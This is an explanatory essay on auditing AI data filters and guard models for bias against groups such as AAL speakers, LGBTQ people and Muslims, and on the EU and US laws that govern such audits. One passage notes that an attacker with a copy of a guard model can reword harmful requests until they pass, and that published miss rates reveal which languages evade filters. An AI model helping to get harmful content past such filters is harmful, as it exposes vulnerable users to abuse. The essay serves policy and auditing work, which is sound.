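Community knowledge can help auditors choose what to test. In April 2025, GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase common among promoters of conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexuality. The model suggested conversion therapy as one approach, although Meta's policies prohibit content promoting it. An auditor who didn't know the phrase might never have tried it. But GLAAD published only one example, which doesn't show how often the failure happened.

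Community experts could become less independent if developers pay them. GLAAD already advises technology companies, and in 2018 it announced a collaboration with Jigsaw. An independent fund could pay the experts instead. Regulators don't depend on developers' money, but a community may not trust them. GLAAD, for example, supports AI regulation but warns that the US Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies have recently taken harmful actions against LGBTQ people.

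The most convincing audit would therefore involve several of these auditors. Academics could design the test, members of the affected groups could label the items, and a regulator or a contract could secure access.

### The case against wide disclosure

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some things private, one of which is that disclosure can help people evade the filters. Someone with a copy of a guard model can privately reword a harmful request until it passes. Website owners who know that "ELI5" raises a page's quality score can add it to worthless pages. A group's false positive rate is much less useful to an attacker, but false negative rates can be sensitive. An abuser can learn which language to use from Sabadin and colleagues' results for Hindi written in Latin letters, but Hindi speakers have a good claim to know how little protection those results show they have.

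Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing discarded data, which may include home addresses, medical details or illegal images. Annotation records can also identify people, especially members of small groups. Hartmann and colleagues want developers to publish annotators' demographics, but acknowledge that this would increase the personal data held about vulnerable people. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* describes several years of work on the same conflict between making algorithms fair and protecting private data. Hartmann and colleagues limited the risk in their own archive by publishing scores and record numbers without the texts. A company could let approved researchers examine discarded data on its own computers and take away only totals.

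Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish a filter's exact recipe. The DataComp-LM project got better models by choosing unusual "good" examples, and a company might not want to share such a discovery. Publishing pass rates by group would reveal far less about the recipe. Commercial incentives seem to affect how much companies disclose. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models.

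Cost is a good reason not to publish everything a filter removes, which can be billions of documents, but a weaker reason not to keep a sample. To distinguish a pass rate of 8% from one of 5%, an auditor would need about 1,050 AAL pages from before filtering. In RedPajama-v2, a dialect classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as AAL. At that rate, a developer would have to save about 580,000 random pages, along with the filter's decision on each. Deas and colleagues found that most pages with that label in C4 weren't really AAL. If the same were true of the saved pages, the sample would need to be several times larger, but even three million pages would be only 0.03% of the pool that Olmo 3's developers chose from.

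## What does the law require of those who run these filters?

No EU or US federal law specifically requires developers of general-purpose chatbots or image generators to measure whether their filters treat groups differently. EU law requires many developers to describe their data filters to regulators on request, and from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess some wider risks of ChatGPT. New York City requires bias audits only of hiring tools, and few employers have published one.

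| Rule, as of December 2026 | Does it reach data filters? | Does it reach output filters? | Who must check? | Who may see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Mostly indirectly | Usually the developer | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, but only to describe them | Barely | Nobody has to test for group gaps | Regulators on request; the public gets a short summary |
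| EU Digital Services Act, very large services | Possibly, as a source of risk | Yes for users' posts; unsettled for chatbot answers | The company and an auditor it pays | Regulators and approved researchers; the public gets an edited report |
| US federal discrimination law | Only through decisions such as hiring | Only through decisions such as hiring | Courts and agencies, usually after a complaint | Mainly the parties |
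| New York City's hiring law | No | Only scores used in hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | The public gets a summary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data. They must look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, take steps to prevent them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

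Article 10 would apply if a developer's quality filter removed most essays in a minority dialect from the training data of an exam-marking system, because quality filtering is one way of cleaning data. However, Article 10 sets no minimum pass-rate ratio. Dialect also isn't itself a protected characteristic, so a regulator would probably have to link the removal of these essays to ethnic origin or another protected ground.

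Article 10 is about datasets, so it doesn't directly govern a guard model that checks a finished system's answers. It would probably cover the guard model's own training data if that model were part of the high-risk system. For most uses, including hiring, developers assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation, and equality bodies can request it through them, but the public has no general right to see it.

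None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard under the Act only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

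A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk by default. If another company builds a hiring tool on the chatbot's underlying model, that company becomes responsible for a high-risk system, although it had no part in filtering the model's pretraining data. Article 10 doesn't make clear how far the company's duties extend to that data.

### Permission to collect group labels

EU data protection law restricts the use of information about people's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the restrictions also cover information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. Software that guesses a person's ethnicity from their dialect would therefore probably face the same restrictions. The restrictions don't cover gender or age.

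The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as people's religion, to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and models. A chatbot developer may therefore use such data to check whether its guard model blocks harmless messages from Muslims more often than those from other users. The article "does not create any obligation" for these other developers to look for bias.

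Three of the article's conditions would affect how a developer audits a filter:

- The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It might have to try made-up sentences before using real people's group labels.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Read literally, this would stop a developer from giving the labels to a university, so the developer would have to do the calculations itself and share only totals.
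- The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. A later auditor couldn't use the same labels to check the original result.

These limits protect people from leaks and misuse, but they make independent checks harder. According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that developers should use sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, and the final text includes that condition. Explicit consent from volunteers is a separate legal basis that developers can also use.

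### Filters inside general-purpose models

The AI Act covers a data filter inside a general-purpose model, mainly by requiring developers to describe it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must keep technical documentation for national regulators and the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. They must also publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the model.

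*Annex XI* requires the technical documentation to include "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", how the developer obtained and selected the data, and methods for detecting identifiable biases "where applicable". A developer that had used FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have to describe that step. It wouldn't have to calculate how many pages in African American Language (AAL) the classifier removed, and if it had never checked for bias against AAL, it would have little to document about it.

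The same annex covers reward models less directly. Developers must state what their model "is designed to optimise for", which should include a reward model's score. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", they must also describe alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together, where applicable. The description of components could include a guard model, but the developer doesn't have to report how often that model wrongly blocks each group.

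Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. It includes a form with recommended lengths of 400 words for describing the training process and 200 for explaining the main design choices. Companies building on the model can't see either answer. Regulators can, but they must ask for the information, give a legal basis and purpose, request only what is strictly necessary, and keep it confidential.

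Companies that build on a model get some information about its data filters. The European Commission's *Annex 12* entitles them to learn about its "curation methodologies". The maker of a hiring tool could find out that the model's developer had used a quality filter and then test whether the finished model handles some dialects badly, but it couldn't examine the pages the filter discarded.

The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* warns that open text boxes can lead to sparse answers and recommends specific criteria for describing data curation. Without such criteria, a developer might satisfy the form with a phrase as vague as the one in Google's Gemma report.

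Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary.

### What the public summary leaves out

The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must list their main datasets and the top 10% of web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They must also explain how they removed illegal content. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of data only as one of three broad ranges.

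The summary is meant partly to help companies judge whether a model's training data are diverse enough to respect non-discrimination rights. But the Commission designed the template to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The summary also describes only the data the developer used, not what the filters removed. If a quality filter discarded 95% of a Black community forum's pages, the summary might still list the forum if the remaining 5% was large enough. A smaller forum might be missing even if the filter had kept every page.

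These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone them. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate summary. The code is useful evidence of compliance, but as the European Parliament points out, only an official standard would create a legal presumption of it. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

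### A new reason to filter more strictly

A ban in the AI Act gives developers a strong reason to use filters. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited them from supplying systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban applies if generating such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards.

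The European Union names data cleaning, refusal training and content filtering among the possible safeguards, so this part of the law covers both data filters and output filters. A developer that misses too many illegal images risks a fine, but the ban includes no penalty for blocking too many harmless pictures of women. This matters because OpenAI's filters for sexual and violent images in DALL·E 2 reduced mentions of women in the captions more than mentions of men.

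The law requires reasonable measures, not such broad filtering, and it excludes non-realistic art and images of people nobody can identify. A narrow filter that allows ordinary pictures of women could comply, and it would be better for women than a strict general nudity filter. The ban also defines intimate parts narrowly, so it doesn't cover removing a hijab from a woman's portrait.

### Appeals and error rates under the Digital Services Act

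The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services that carry other people's content. If a social network removes a user's post, it must explain why and say whether it used automated tools. All but the smallest companies must also let the user complain free of charge and must involve a person in the decision. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. These rights could help someone whose affectionate use of a reclaimed slur was removed as hate speech.

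The DSA's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints fit chatbots poorly. The duty to give reasons covers content that users supply and a service stores, but a chatbot generates the blocked answer itself. The right to complain applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, not to private chats or search engines. So a user whose harmless question about being gay triggers a refusal would probably have no right of appeal. A custom chatbot that a user publishes for others may be different because it is more like content on a platform.

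The DSA also contains the nearest thing to a duty to publish error rates by group. Platforms must report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break these figures down by official EU language. This could reveal a filter that worked badly in Maltese or Greek. But platforms could leave out Arabic and Hindi, which aren't official EU languages. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models missed the most hate in those two languages. Platforms also don't have to break the figures down by dialect, religion or ethnic group.

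### Does the DSA reach ChatGPT?

*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published by the European Commission on 31 August 2026, classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. Those rights include non-discrimination, so a filter that blocked far more harmless questions about Islam than about Christianity could belong in the assessment.

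It isn't clear whether the duties cover ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million EU users. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. They add that a model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its outputs, affects the information users see. By that reasoning, the assessment could also cover data filters. The Commission hasn't settled either point.

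The law treats chatbots inside social networks differently. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, from Agence Europe, cites a Commission source who said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. For AI inside a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk assessment and audit come first, and the AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials examining a chatbot under the DSA might therefore be unable to use a description of its training filter obtained under the AI Act.

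Very large services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company publishes the audit report but may remove confidential information. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, so the audit needn't include false positive rates by group unless the risk assessment or the auditor's own methods require them.

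Researchers have stronger rights than the public. Once a national regulator has vetted them and approved their project, they can request internal data to study systemic risks or the company's response to those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers who haven't been vetted can still request data that are publicly accessible through the service's interface.

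From January 2027, for example, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for a sample of blocked searches. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change the request if it threatened security or trade secrets. Even if the request succeeded, the company might have no record of which groups its users belong to, and access rights don't require it to create one. Researchers would therefore find it easier to study text about a group than text written by its members.

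### Discrimination law and state laws in the United States

US discrimination law applies to particular decisions and relationships, such as hiring, housing and credit. An employment practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate, provided that it disproportionately excludes members of a protected group and the employer can't justify it. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disproportionate exclusion. This is equivalent to flagging a pass-rate ratio below 0.8.

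An employer could therefore face a claim if its screening tool rejected too many Black applicants, and a skewed training filter might help explain why it did. But a developer who removed AAL from a general chatbot's training data hasn't rejected anyone for a job. A federal law against racial discrimination in contracts might protect a paying subscriber, who would have to prove that the company discriminated intentionally.

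Enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without discriminatory intent. The order didn't repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue under those that allow it.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It would also have required many of the companies using such systems to carry out regular impact assessments. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement relies more on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review than on assessments of bias. Both versions concern decisions about things such as jobs and loans, so neither was written for a filter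 that removes web pages or blocks a chatbot's answer.

California's AB 2013 applies more directly to training filters. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the datasets and why. As in the EU, a developer can comply without saying whose material it removed.

### Federal orders on bias and state laws

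A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It covers only federal purchases, but it could influence training data, reward models and output filters, since developers can use any of these to change a model's answers. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing instructions, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights. The order doesn't require tests of whether filters block some groups' harmless speech more often than others'.

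A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. It singled out Colorado's original law on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI systems to give false answers. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the state laws remain in force unless a court, Congress or the state itself removes them. The order may still discourage other states from requiring audits.

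### New York City's experience with mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of what happens when a government requires bias audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent audit, no more than a year old, of certain automated tools they use to hire or promote people. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

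The auditor calculates pass-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the audit may not show how the tool treats the smallest groups.

If a tool scores candidates but doesn't select them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. In the earlier example of two groups with average scores of 0 and −0.3, about 56% of the first group and 44% of the second would score above the median, a ratio of 0.79. If the employer interviewed only people who scored above 2, the ratio would be 0.47, but the published audit would still report 0.79.

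Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that has no such tool.

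The regulator did little to detect violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools. Rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

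### Audits, voluntary standards or neither

Supporters of mandatory independent audits argue that developers won't voluntarily publish damaging results. The fall in the transparency index supports this argument, as does the lack of information in most technical reports about what filters remove. New York's record shows that a law needs a regulator that looks for violations, a clear rule about who is covered, and a measurement taken at the threshold the company actually uses. Too few employers there published audits to conclude that audits can't work. For a chatbot, the regulator would also have to decide which groups to measure and what counts as harmless.

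That difficulty is the best argument for voluntary standards, which experts can revise as measurements improve. The US standards agency NIST has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, including harmful bias, and a companion guide for generative AI. Developers can try several measures before a legislature fixes one in law, as New York did with the median. But companies can decline to follow voluntary standards, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's code in 2025. Experts can also be slow to settle the details, as they were with the late European standards. A reasonable middle course would be to require record-keeping and published results but leave the choice of method open for longer.

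Others object to official influence over filters altogether, because deciding what a chatbot may say or learn is close to deciding what people may read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that social media companies' choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. It didn't decide how far that protection extends to AI systems. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the same year, it held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. A government that threatened a developer for filtering out too many conservative pages, or too few, could violate that principle. It has more freedom when choosing which models to buy, though a large enough contract may influence the models everyone else gets.

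The objection is strongest against a rule about which speech a filter must keep. It is weaker against a duty to publish facts about the filter's errors, but even disclosure rules can raise it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. Auditing a guard model against an official definition of harmless speech would invite the same challenge. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking how often, for each group, the filter's decisions violate the developer's own policy, but such an audit would miss any unfairness in the policy itself.
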